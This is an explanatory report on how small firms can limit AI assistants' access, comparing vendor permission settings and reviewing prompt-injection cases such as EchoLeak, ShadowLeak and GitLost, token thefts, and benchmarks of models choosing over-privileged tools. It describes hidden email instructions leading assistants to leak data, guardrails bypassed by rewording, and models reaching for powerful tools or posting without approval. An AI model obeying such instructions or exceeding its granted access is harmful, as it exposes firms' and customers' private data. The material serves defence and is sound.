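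These four settings don't apply to workspace agents, whose builder decides when they must ask for approval. The default for write actions is "Always ask", but the builder can change it to "Never ask" or choose a rule for each action. The builder can also restrict an action, for instance by allowing email only to addresses at the firm's own domain. In a small firm the builder is probably whoever wanted the job automated, and that person has an obvious reason to turn the prompts off.

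### Claude: permissions for each tool

Claude allows less by default. On both the Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to add a connector before anyone can use it, and each employee then normally signs in with their own account, according to Anthropic's connector guide as of 25 November 2026. File transfer through connectors is also off on both plans until an owner enables it.

After a connector is added, the owner can set each of its tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", or set a whole category at once, such as every tool that writes or deletes. These settings apply to everyone in the organisation, and members can't override them. For example, an owner can let Claude search and summarise email but block it from sending any. This may be the most useful control for a small firm in either vendor's product, and it is included in the Team plan.

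The Enterprise plan adds permissions by role. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* gives the example of a role that can search Jira, a system for tracking work, but can't use any other Jira tool. Claude applies the stricter of the role's permission and the organisation-wide setting. But when one person holds several roles, the most permissive role applies. If a firm blocks the accounting connector in the "Sales" role, a salesperson whose other role allows it can still use it, although the settings screen shows a warning. The Team plan has no such roles, so a firm using it can't make this mistake, but it has to choose one setting per tool for everybody.

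### Claude Cowork and the meaning of "Needs approval"

The owner's settings are harder to interpret in Claude Cowork, which handles longer tasks such as organising a folder or reconciling accounts. Cowork is on by default for both plans. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists three modes as of 24 November 2026. In "Manually approve", Claude waits for a person's approval before using a "Needs approval" tool. In "Automatically approve", Claude uses the same tool without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and in "Skip all approvals" it does so with no check.

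"Blocked" applies in all three modes, but "Needs approval" requires a person's approval only in the first. An owner who sets the email tool to "Needs approval" could reasonably but wrongly expect someone to look at each message. Members can't change the owner's setting, but they can switch modes during a session. The owner can prevent some of this by removing "Automatically approve" from the whole organisation's menu.

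In automatic mode, a tool set to "Always allow" skips both the automated check and the prompt, unless its connector marks it as destructive. However, Anthropic says that Claude always needs explicit permission to permanently delete files in Cowork.

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic described automatic approval as the default starting mode for new tasks on Team plans, and as off by default on Enterprise plans. By 27 November, it had reworded this to say that the mode was still rolling out as the default on Team plans. A Team firm's new tasks may or may not start in automatic mode, depending on whether the rollout has reached the firm, and members who have already chosen a mode keep their choice. New Enterprise tasks still start in "Manually approve", except in Cowork's side panel in the Chrome browser, where they already start in automatic mode.

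The Team plan also lets Cowork sessions run in the cloud by default, where they continue after an employee closes the laptop, while the Enterprise plan has cloud sessions off by default.

Another Cowork setting is stricter and is the same on both plans. By default, members can't set a connector's write tools to "Always allow", and Anthropic says they must approve those tools task by task. Anthropic's descriptions leave it unclear whether a person must still approve them in automatic mode. The description of the setting suggests so, but the description of the mode suggests that the automated check can replace that approval. A firm can find out in a minute by asking Claude, in automatic mode, to email the owner a test message.

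Anthropic is also gradually introducing a personal setting called "Always ask", which is meant to make Claude stop before every use of a chosen tool, in every mode. The setting covers only that tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another.

### The promise to small businesses

In spring 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Small Business, a package of connectors and ready-made workflows that runs inside Cowork. It connects Claude to products such as QuickBooks for accounting and PayPal for payments. In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised that "you approve before anything sends, posts, or pays". It also told owners that they could approve a plan first or, when ready, "let it run end-to-end". That option is hard to reconcile with the promise unless approving the plan counts as approving every message in it.

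The workflows themselves are cautiously designed. Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin* lists one called invoice-chase, which does almost exactly what the bookkeeper wanted. It ranks overdue invoices and drafts a reminder for each, taking the customer's payment history into account. Another reads a customer's complaint and drafts a reply. The guide repeats the promise and says the workflows "draft, propose, and stage".

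Each workflow, however, is a set of written instructions to the model, and its connectors can do more than those instructions call for. According to Anthropic, the PayPal connector covers invoicing, disputes and refunds as well as the settlements that a cash forecast needs. Whether a person sees a refund before it goes out depends on the tool's permission and the Cowork mode. In "Manually approve", with the refund tool at "Needs approval", the software enforces the launch promise. In "Automatically approve", the promise depends on the model following its instructions and on the automated check catching it when it doesn't. Anthropic says that the check can miss risky actions, and suggests staying close or returning to manual approval for "money, messages sent as you, important files", which are largely what the launch promise covered.

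By 22 November 2026, Anthropic's product page, *Claude for small business*, had different wording. It tells owners that "You choose how often Claude asks for approval", which describes Cowork more accurately. It still promises that Claude won't submit payroll or file anything. But it also advertises that a customer who writes at nine in the evening will get a reply with two meeting times before the owner wakes up, which means the owner can't approve the reply before it is sent. The page recommends Pro for one person and Team for larger businesses, which steers them towards the plan on which automatic approval is becoming the default.

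### Claude in Slack

Claude's Slack feature, which was in public beta on 2 December 2026, differs between the plans in a similar way. When an employee asks Claude a question in a shared channel, Claude can answer using connectors from that employee's own account, such as a calendar or mailbox. Anthropic says this is on for every Team organisation and needs no setup by an administrator.

Claude could post something from a private mailbox where a whole Slack channel can read it. It asks the employee before it first uses their connectors, and the employee can choose to review every result or only those that an automated check flags as sensitive. An Enterprise administrator can require review of every result, but on the Team plan only the employee can decide. Neither plan has a switch that turns off connector use in Slack, so an owner who wants to keep a service out of Slack has to restrict its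 connector for Claude as a whole.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Google Workspace

Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Google Workspace are part of the office suites that already hold a firm's mail and files, so nobody has to add a connector for that data. Both assistants work from what the signed-in employee can already open, so from the first day they can draw on a forgotten pay review in a folder shared with that employee.

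The suite's administrator can control outside assistants' access through consent settings in Microsoft Entra or Google's settings to trust, limit or block an outside app. A firm on a Business or Team plan can use these controls to make up for some of what its assistant plan lacks, provided the administrator knows they exist. They don't restrict Copilot or Gemini, which are part of the suite.

For Copilot and Gemini, the controls against oversharing depend on the suite's licence. Both vendors change their licences often, so the 2025 terms below are mainly useful as a guide to what to ask before buying. Microsoft included SharePoint Advanced Management, a set of tools for finding and restricting overshared sites, with its Copilot licences. To stop Copilot from using files with a chosen sensitivity label, a firm needed a data loss prevention feature that came with Microsoft's more expensive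 compliance licences. Google included Gemini in its Business plans but kept one of the main tools for limiting what it might find, data loss prevention for Drive, mainly for its Enterprise plans. That tool detects sensitive files and restricts how people share them.

### Do smaller plans get broader defaults and fewer controls?

The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic plans as of November 2026, except that the default for Microsoft write actions dates from March.

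| | ChatGPT Business | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Team | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reading | Apps enabled; employees connect accounts | A selected set of apps in new workspaces; others generally off | Nothing until an owner adds a connector | Nothing until an owner adds a connector |
| Default writing | Drive actions on; Microsoft write actions off | Drive actions off | Cowork tasks moving to automatic approval | Most Cowork tasks start with manual approval |
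| Per-role control | Not for app access | Yes | No; one setting per tool for everyone | Yes, by connector and tool |
| Content limits | None for Drive, Teams or Outlook | Available where enabled | By tool; the source account decides which files | By tool; the source account decides which files |
| Logs | Mainly usage figures | Exportable records of connector calls, for eligible workspaces | Cowork events, sent to the firm's own monitoring tool | The same, plus session records for compliance |

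The suspicion that small-firm plans allow more by default holds up well for ChatGPT. Business starts with more apps and Drive actions enabled, and it had workspace agents enabled at launch. For Claude, the suspicion holds for automatic approval and cloud sessions but not for connectors, which are off by default on both plans. Each product also has exceptions, such as Computer History on ChatGPT Business and the Chrome side panel on Claude Enterprise.

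Both vendors offer fewer controls on their smaller plans. Per-role settings would help a firm of 100 people with separate departments, but a firm of eight may not have enough people to fill the roles. The lack of content limits is more serious because small firms tend to share files loosely.

The value of logs is harder to judge, because many small firms would gain little from them day to day but would badly need them after an incident. OpenAI provides logs of connector calls only to eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces. It designed them to feed security teams' monitoring systems and aims to deliver nearly all of them within 30 minutes. Claude Team can send out a record of tool calls, file access and approval decisions, but the firm needs a monitoring tool to receive it and someone to read it.

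A larger plan isn't safer if nobody configures it. When Anthropic switches on connector permissions for an Enterprise customer, for example, every existing custom role starts with all connectors set to "Always allow", so only the organisation-wide settings limit what connectors can do. A Team owner who has blocked the tools that send and delete has tighter limits than an Enterprise customer who has left both the role and organisation-wide permissions unrestricted.

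### The vendors' case for quick setup

In its launch announcement, Anthropic argues for easy setup by saying that small businesses have been slower than larger companies to adopt AI, partly because few tools and little training suit the way they work. It says these businesses produce 44% of US output and employ nearly half of the private-sector workforce. They often use AI only in a chat window, where the owner has to copy everything in and out by hand. One-click connectors and ready-made workflows are meant to remove that manual work.

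The Enterprise controls give this argument some support. Anthropic's guide to role-based permissions has eleven steps and advises administrators to export a list of members first, in case they need to restore somebody's access. If an administrator moves people to custom roles too early, those people immediately lose the features the roles control. An owner who had to complete these steps before sending a first invoice reminder might well give up, or connect everything through a personal account that the firm can't manage.

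Automatic approval can also be safer than the alternative. If people who are tired of prompts would otherwise switch them all off, an imperfect check is better than none. Anthropic offers the mode in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, as a safer option than skipping approvals altogether, and says it tested the mode internally and with outside attackers before making it the default. How well the check works and how people respond to frequent prompts are covered later.

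The defaults can still be narrow. A package can install in one click and block sending until the owner is satisfied with the drafts and allows it. Anthropic already does something similar for small firms that use software Anthropic has no connector for. Claude builds the connection itself, and Anthropic describes the result as "Read-only to start; any changes wait for your approval."

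## How too much access turns into loss

Excess access can lead to loss in four ways. Someone outside the firm can hide instructions in content that the assistant reads. A thief can steal a connector's token. The assistant can make a mistake with no attacker involved, or it can show a file to a colleague who shouldn't see it. A control that stops one of these may do nothing about another. For example, an approval prompt can't slow a thief who uses a stolen token without opening the assistant.

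### Hidden instructions in an email

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An outsider could send an employee a single email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could then leak whatever mail and files it had gathered for its answer. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences in turn, including a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions.

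Copilot could draw on everything the employee could open, though a typical question needs only a few messages or files. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the default settings left customers open to the attack but that, according to Microsoft, no attacker obtained sensitive user data. Only Microsoft could block the route by which data could leave, but a firm that had corrected its old file-sharing permissions would have had less data at risk.

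ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature for longer research tasks. Radware, the security company that found it, gives an example in *ShadowLeak* (2025). An employee who has connected Gmail asks for a summary of the day's email. One message contains hidden instructions that make ChatGPT send names, addresses and other details from the inbox to a website the attacker controls. Even a simple version of the attack worked about half the time in Radware's tests. Radware told OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

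The summary required only one day's mail. ChatGPT could also read other mail and open web pages, and it leaked the details by opening a web page. A read-only Gmail scope would not have helped, since ChatGPT never had to send an email. Turning off web access while the mailbox was connected would have stopped the leak. Radware sensibly advises firms to put "reading" and "acting" under separate scopes and accounts, but this works against this kind of attack only if the firm counts opening a web address as acting.

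### Private code in a public comment

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On a public repository, outsiders can usually post an "issue", such as a question or a bug report. In 2026 the security company Noma found that it could use an issue to extract private files from an organisation that had automated its replies to issues with GitHub Agentic Workflows. Noma called the flaw GitLost.

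InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a GitHub workflow in which an AI agent read an issue once it was assigned and posted a comment in response. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a request from sales management, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma got past them by varying the wording.

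The private repository was called "testlocal" and seems to have existed for the experiment, so this was a demonstration. In a real case, the firm could have deleted the comment but not the copies other people had made. To answer an issue, the agent would normally need to read only the repository containing it. If the agent had been able to read only that repository, GitHub would have refused its request for the private file, even if the model had been persuaded to request it.

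SecurityWeek describes GitLost as a critical vulnerability. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* describes it as a configuration mistake and notes that GitHub's own guidance recommends least privilege. Both descriptions seem fair, but the second is more useful to customers because they can change the configuration without waiting for GitHub.

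An earlier attack on GitHub users shows why people grant the broader access anyway. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that holds one of GitHub's older, broad tokens. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack, but the user's next task might be to fix some code, and the one after that might involve another repository, so it is easier to issue one token that covers everything.

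### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and GitLost, the assistant could read private data, read text from strangers, and send information out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. Microsoft (2026) gives much the same warning about AI workflows on GitHub, after it found injection attempts in public repositories that used tools from several vendors. One attempt hid text that a browser wouldn't display but the model would still read.

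Remove any one of the three and a hidden instruction can do much less. For the bookkeeper's assistant at the building-supplies firm, the possibilities look like this:

| What the assistant can do | What a hidden instruction could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read customers' email and the ledger, but send nothing | Mislead the bookkeeper with a false answer |
| Read one incoming message and reply, but open no other mail or records | Send a false or embarrassing reply in the firm's name |
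| Read the ledger and send messages, but read nothing written by outsiders | Nothing, because it never reaches the assistant |
| All of these | Send the list of debtors to a stranger |

Parkinson and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the assistant's combined permissions, so no single tool call reveals it. An owner can therefore easily approve a dangerous combination by accident. For example, a bookkeeper might ask for the assistant to have mail access in March to find correspondence with late payers, ledger access in May to check balances, and web browsing in September to look up a customer's address. Each request is reasonable, but together they could let strangers obtain the list of debtors, which the owner was never asked to approve.

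A single read-only scope on an inbox gives an assistant both private data and text written by strangers. Any tool that can reach the outside world adds the third ingredient, a way to send that data out. An owner who thinks web browsing is harmless could easily miss that it is one of these tools.

The access needed to cause a loss can also be spread over several assistants. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses risks that appear only when agents influence one another. For example, one assistant might read customers' email and save notes in a shared folder, while another reads that folder and the ledger and emails statements to customers. An instruction hidden in a customer's email could then reach the second assistant through a note, even though nobody thought that assistant read outside text. Parisel's method looks for places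 where one agent can write something that another can read, then uses a score to identify the links that matter. Parisel illustrates the method on a model company and has not shown that it predicts real losses, but a small firm can do the basic check on paper.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

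- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". A new session starts without the previous text in the model's working memory, so a firm can sometimes split a job between sessions, as a later section explains.

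Property C is broader than Willison's channel to the outside because it also includes changing things. The rule therefore also covers a hidden instruction to delete the customer records, even though deleting them would leak no data.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. The designer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, give it no private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A small firm will usually have to restrict sending, because it can't ignore mail from new customers and an email assistant without access to the firm's mail isn't much use. A list of trusted senders would also let some malicious messages through, since a colleague may forward a customer's message and an attacker may take over a supplier's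 account.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also does not help if the person supervising approves everything without reading it.

### When the assistant has to answer customers

The Rule of Two is hard to apply to customers' questions about their orders, one of the jobs small firms most want to hand over. To answer "where is my order?", an assistant must read a stranger's email, look up the order and send a reply. That requires all three properties, so a person has to check every reply. If the firm gets 60 such questions a day and each check takes a minute, checking takes an hour a day. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit to the rule, such as background jobs where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

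The rule treats each property as either present or absent, so it does not account for differences in how much harm an assistant could do. An assistant that can only look up one delivery date and send it to the address on the customer's record has all three properties, as does one that can read the whole ledger and email anyone. A hidden instruction could make the second assistant send out the list of debtors, but could make the first do little more than tell a customer about their own order.

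This holds only if ordinary software enforces the limits. The lookup tool should identify the customer from the firm's records, not from a customer number chosen by the model. The reply should go to the stored address, because a sender's address can be forged. The software should also put the delivery date into fixed wording, because a hidden instruction could otherwise make the assistant promise a refund. An assistant with these limits roughly follows David C's rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. It might even satisfy Meta's rule, which accepts trusted recipients and reliable automatic validation. That depends on what "trusted" and "reliable" mean, which the rule doesn't settle.

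Taken literally, the rule also forbids the operating envelope for chasing invoices, because saving a draft or adding a tag changes something. Meta probably doesn't intend such a strict reading, since its email example allows drafts that a person checks before sending. A small firm could reasonably apply property C only to changes that leave the firm or that it can't restore. It should be careful about what counts as leaving the firm, though, because a calendar entry may email an invitation to every guest, and a document may sit in a folder that a customer can open.

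### Stolen tokens

None of these limits on the assistant stop a thief who has taken its token.

This happened on a large scale in August 2025 to customers of Salesloft, whose Drift product provides an AI chatbot for company websites. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other services, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They copied data from Salesforce between about 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruders also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift's email feature, according to the security company Wiz.

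Google said the theft did not involve any flaw in Salesforce, which had accepted valid tokens. Customers heard about the theft late. On 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning the stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google warned the public on 26 August, about a week after the copying seems to have stopped.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, and Google disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. These steps ended the access but could not undo the theft. Some of the affected companies believe the thieves wanted customer contact details and support records to use in later attacks.

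A website chatbot probably needs to look up visitors and add new contacts, but it has no obvious need to read support records in bulk. If a customer had connected Drift through a Salesforce account limited to contacts, the thieves could have taken contact details but not support records. Shorter-lived access might also have helped. If the thieves had the tokens by the end of June, those tokens, or the refresh tokens stolen with them, still worked more than five weeks later.

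In 2026, an attacker broke into Vercel, which hosts websites for developers, through an AI product that Vercel had never bought. According to Context.ai's *Security Update*, at least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Someone who had broken into Context.ai then seems to have used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker decrypted some environment variables (settings that programs read when they run) that Vercel had classed as non-sensitive.

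An office suite needs the documents that people open in it, which is roughly what Google's per-file scope covers. A token with only that scope would have given the attacker much less access. Vercel could also have used Google's administrator settings to stop staff from connecting unapproved apps. Context.ai, which has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, says that Vercel's configuration appears to have allowed the grant. Blocking unapproved apps is still good advice for a small firm, where one employee's free trial can otherwise expose a work account without the owner knowing.

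Context.ai says it learned only about a month after the break-in that the intruder had probably taken tokens. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that Vercel thinks the break-in may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. A vendor's first report may therefore be too reassuring, so a firm that has connected the vendor's product would do better to revoke the token straight away and investigate afterwards.

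### Mistakes, and files shown to colleagues

An assistant can also misuse its access when nobody is attacking it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. These choices don't always do damage, but an assistant can't choose a bulk-delete tool if it doesn't have access to one.

Meta seems to have had a different kind of mistake in March 2026. Hacker Noob Tips (2026) reports that one of Meta's internal agents posted bad advice on an internal forum without a person's approval. This reportedly set off a chain of events that exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. These details should be treated with some caution because the source is an anonymous tutorial blog.

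The agent only needed to read the forum question and draft an answer, but it could also post. If it had been allowed only to draft, someone would have had a chance to catch the bad advice, though that person might have believed it too. Limiting the files the agent could read might have made no difference, since the exposure apparently came from what happened after the post. Ending the exposure kept more people from seeing the data but could not reverse the disclosure to employees who had already seen it.

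A small firm can disclose a file to colleagues even if nobody makes a mistake that day. For example, a driver might ask about drivers' pay, and the assistant might quote the salary review because it is in an old "Office" folder that the whole company can open. Nothing in the log would look unusual. The assistant needed at most the published pay scale to answer, so the firm can fix the problem by restricting the folder. If the assistant uses the finance director's connection to read files, the firm needs to change the account instead, because the folder's permissions may already be correct.

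Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, says the private repository in the GitLost case was an organisational boundary that worked only while every reader was a human employee. The "Office" folder is a similar boundary.

### How often losses happen

A firm can't judge from these cases how likely a loss is. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and GitLost, and the reports of them identify no victims, whereas the Salesloft and Vercel cases were real break-ins. Token theft may therefore be the bigger danger, but it is also easier to see. A theft from hundreds of organisations attracts Google's investigators. With ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers without crossing the firm's own network, so Radware says the firm would have had no clear traces to examine. Radware sells protection for AI agents and has reason to stress the danger, but its explanation is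 plausible.

Databases of AI incidents do not reliably measure losses. The OECD's incident monitor includes the ShadowLeak flaw, under the entry *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), because it "could have directly led to harm". A count of such entries therefore mixes possible losses with actual ones. It will also miss many small losses, since a twelve-person firm whose assistant sends a customer the wrong attachment may apologise and tell nobody else.

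Excess access is easier to measure than loss. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. But if almost every workflow has too much access, and most presumably never cause a loss, excess access doesn't help much in predicting which ones will.

Calculating a loss rate requires the number of losses, the number of firms with connected assistants, and how long each firm has used them. A reliable rate for small firms may not exist. A firm also can't learn much from the absence of losses at similar firms. Suppose 30 similar firms each use an assistant for a year and none has a loss. If each firm independently has a yearly chance p of a loss, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − p)³⁰. This is still 5% when p is about 9.5%, so the clean record is compatible with nearly one firm in ten having a loss each year. The calculation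 also assumes that all 30 firms would have noticed a loss.

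## Restricting access task by task

After the firm trimmed its permissions layer by layer, the bookkeeper's assistant could still perform 7,000 operations on files, though chasing six invoices might involve only forty files. The extra access would matter less if the assistant reliably chose the narrowest tool for the job, but many models don't. Researchers have therefore built software that works out what each task needs and blocks everything else. Most of this software is still at the research stage, but a small firm can copy some of the ideas by hand.

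### Do models choose the narrow tool?

Yang, Bu and colleagues tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks they published in June 2026 (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*). Each task comes with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege tools, any of which can complete it alone. In one task, the user asks for a change to an employee's manager after a reorganisation. The lower-privilege tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and log. The higher-privilege tools write directly to the database, skip the personnel department's processing, or use master credentials to change every company directory at once.

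Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool without first trying a narrow one in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that firms can run on their own computers, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The test encouraged models to use powerful tools they didn't need. The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a service being down for maintenance. A second call would have worked, but the powerful tools worked the first time. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool unnecessarily in 53 tasks, and 48 of these lapses followed an error. It had tried one narrow tool in 13 tasks and two in 35, and in the other 5 it went straight to a powerful tool.

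In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same tasks on eight models. When they removed the tool errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks, compared with at least 56.6% when the errors were present. The headline rates therefore mostly measure how a model reacts when a tool breaks. A firm's connectors also fail when tokens expire or services go down, but rarely on every first call, so the rates probably overstate how often models use powerful tools in daily work.

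ToolPrivBench's rates also exclude cases where the model tries each of the three narrow tools once and then uses a powerful one, although retrying any of the narrow tools would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues counted these cases too, the rate rose from 18.0% to 87.3% for Kimi K2.5, from 5.7% to 16.0% for GPT-5.2, and from 1.5% to 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Their results were otherwise close to the June figures for several models, but not all. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9% in October and 55.9% in June, so the figure for any one model is only a rough guide. The October test is newer, but its models are mostly the same. The researchers used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, only to help prepare the experiment, so a firm can't tell from these results how the assistant it rents today would behave.

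### Instructions, training and labels

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to stop models from using unnecessarily powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, went from refusing 21.6% of these requests to 85.8%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Changing an employee's manager is a harmless request, so training a model only to refuse harmful ones doesn't teach it to be careful about how it makes the change.

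Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers rewarded three small Qwen3 models for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalised them for switching to powerful ones too early. On the benchmark, Qwen3-8B fell to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. A written instruction to prefer narrow tools also helped these models, but it helped less than training and its effect weakened as errors accumulated. A firm that rents its assistant can't retrain the model, so it depends on the vendor to do this training.

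Parkinson and his co-authors tried the simpler approach of telling the model how powerful each tool is. They labelled each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared the labels with a written instruction to use minimum permissions and to retry a failed tool before moving to a stronger one, with both together, and with neither.

The table gives the results for the five larger models. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool while a narrow one was still untried. The second is the percentage it completed using only narrow tools.

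| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 3.9 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.0 / 18.8 | 0.9 / 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 14.2 | 3.9 / 19.9 | 1.7 / 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 20.0 |

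Labels alone halved the first figure for Qwen3.5-397B but hardly changed the second. One task, publishing an article, shows why. Without labels or the instruction, the model tried one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools once and then used the same powerful one. With the instruction as well, it retried the first tool, which worked. The advice to retry seems to explain much of the improvement, which fits the finding that errors cause most of the trouble.

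Claude's low completion figures are less concerning than they seem because it usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Many bookkeepers would prefer this to an assistant that bypasses access restrictions.

To check that the labels didn't work merely by adding text, the researchers also tried labels giving each tool's typical response time. These didn't significantly lower the first figure for any model, and they raised it by 12.1 points for DeepSeek. The privilege labels were unusually good because their numbers separated the narrow tools from the powerful ones in every task. When the researchers replaced 30% of these numbers with random ones, the labels kept most of their effect on the two small models tested. A few labeling mistakes may therefore do little harm, but a model might also follow a label that an attacker had falsified. The researchers ran each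 condition only once, with simulated tools.

A small firm usually can't edit a vendor's tool descriptions, but it can often add a standing instruction. The instruction could tell the assistant to use the tool with the least access, retry after an error, and stop and report if the retry fails. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't block access to more powerful tools. Even with both labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of tasks, and none of these tests included an attacker.

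### Checking each call outside the model

A firmer approach puts separate software between the model and its tools. The software reads the task, works out the smallest set of tools and arguments the task needs, and checks every call against that set. Arguments are the details of a call, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the full set at the start. When the bookkeeper types "chase the overdue invoices", the software can't list the customers until it has seen the ledger. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that updates its rules as the task proceeds. Applied to the invoices, it would work roughly like this:

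1. A language model reads the bookkeeper's request and writes the first rule, which allows the assistant only to list unpaid invoices due before 1 October.
2. The ledger returns six customers. The model proposes new rules that let the assistant read mail from those six addresses and save drafts to them. This enlarges what the assistant can do, so it needs approval.
3. One customer turns out to have paid. The model proposes removing that address, and the change takes effect automatically because it only takes access away.
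4. Another customer's email contains a hidden instruction to send the list of debtors to a stranger. If the assistant tries, no rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it.

The hidden instruction might also cause the model that writes the rules to allow sending. But that change would expand the assistant's access, so it too would have to wait for approval. A conventional program compares the old and new rules by logic, so the wording of an email can't make it classify an expansion as a reduction.

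Progent cut attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on assistants, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the assistants remained about as useful as before, and that only 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

The approver is the weak point, because legitimate and malicious requests for wider access both come from something the assistant has just read. If Progent automatically refuses every request, the bookkeeper's task stops at step 2. If it accepts every request, the attacker only has to fool the model that writes the rules. If it asks a person, that person has to notice that one of the requests is odd.

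The model that writes the rules can also make mistakes. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that were unnecessary or sensitive. Making the model more cautious would reduce the number of permissions it wrongly grants, but could easily lead it to leave out more of the ones the task needs.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because hostile text could lead it to loosen its own rules. The approval step in the May 2026 version largely fixes this. The paper's criticism that Progent checks only tool calls still applies. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant tell the bookkeeper that a customer has paid, there is no forbidden call for Progent to block.

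### MiniScope, AgenTRIM and PAuth

MiniScope works with the permission scopes that services already offer. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it ranks scopes by which ones contain others, finds the lowest-weight set that covers the assistant's plan, and asks the user to approve that set. The paper objects that there may be no single smallest set. Suppose the assistant needs a customer's phone number, which is in both the mailbox and the customer records. Either scope would do and neither contains the other, so the choice depends on which data the firm would rather expose. MiniScope uses its weights to choose between them, but the user may not realise there was a choice.

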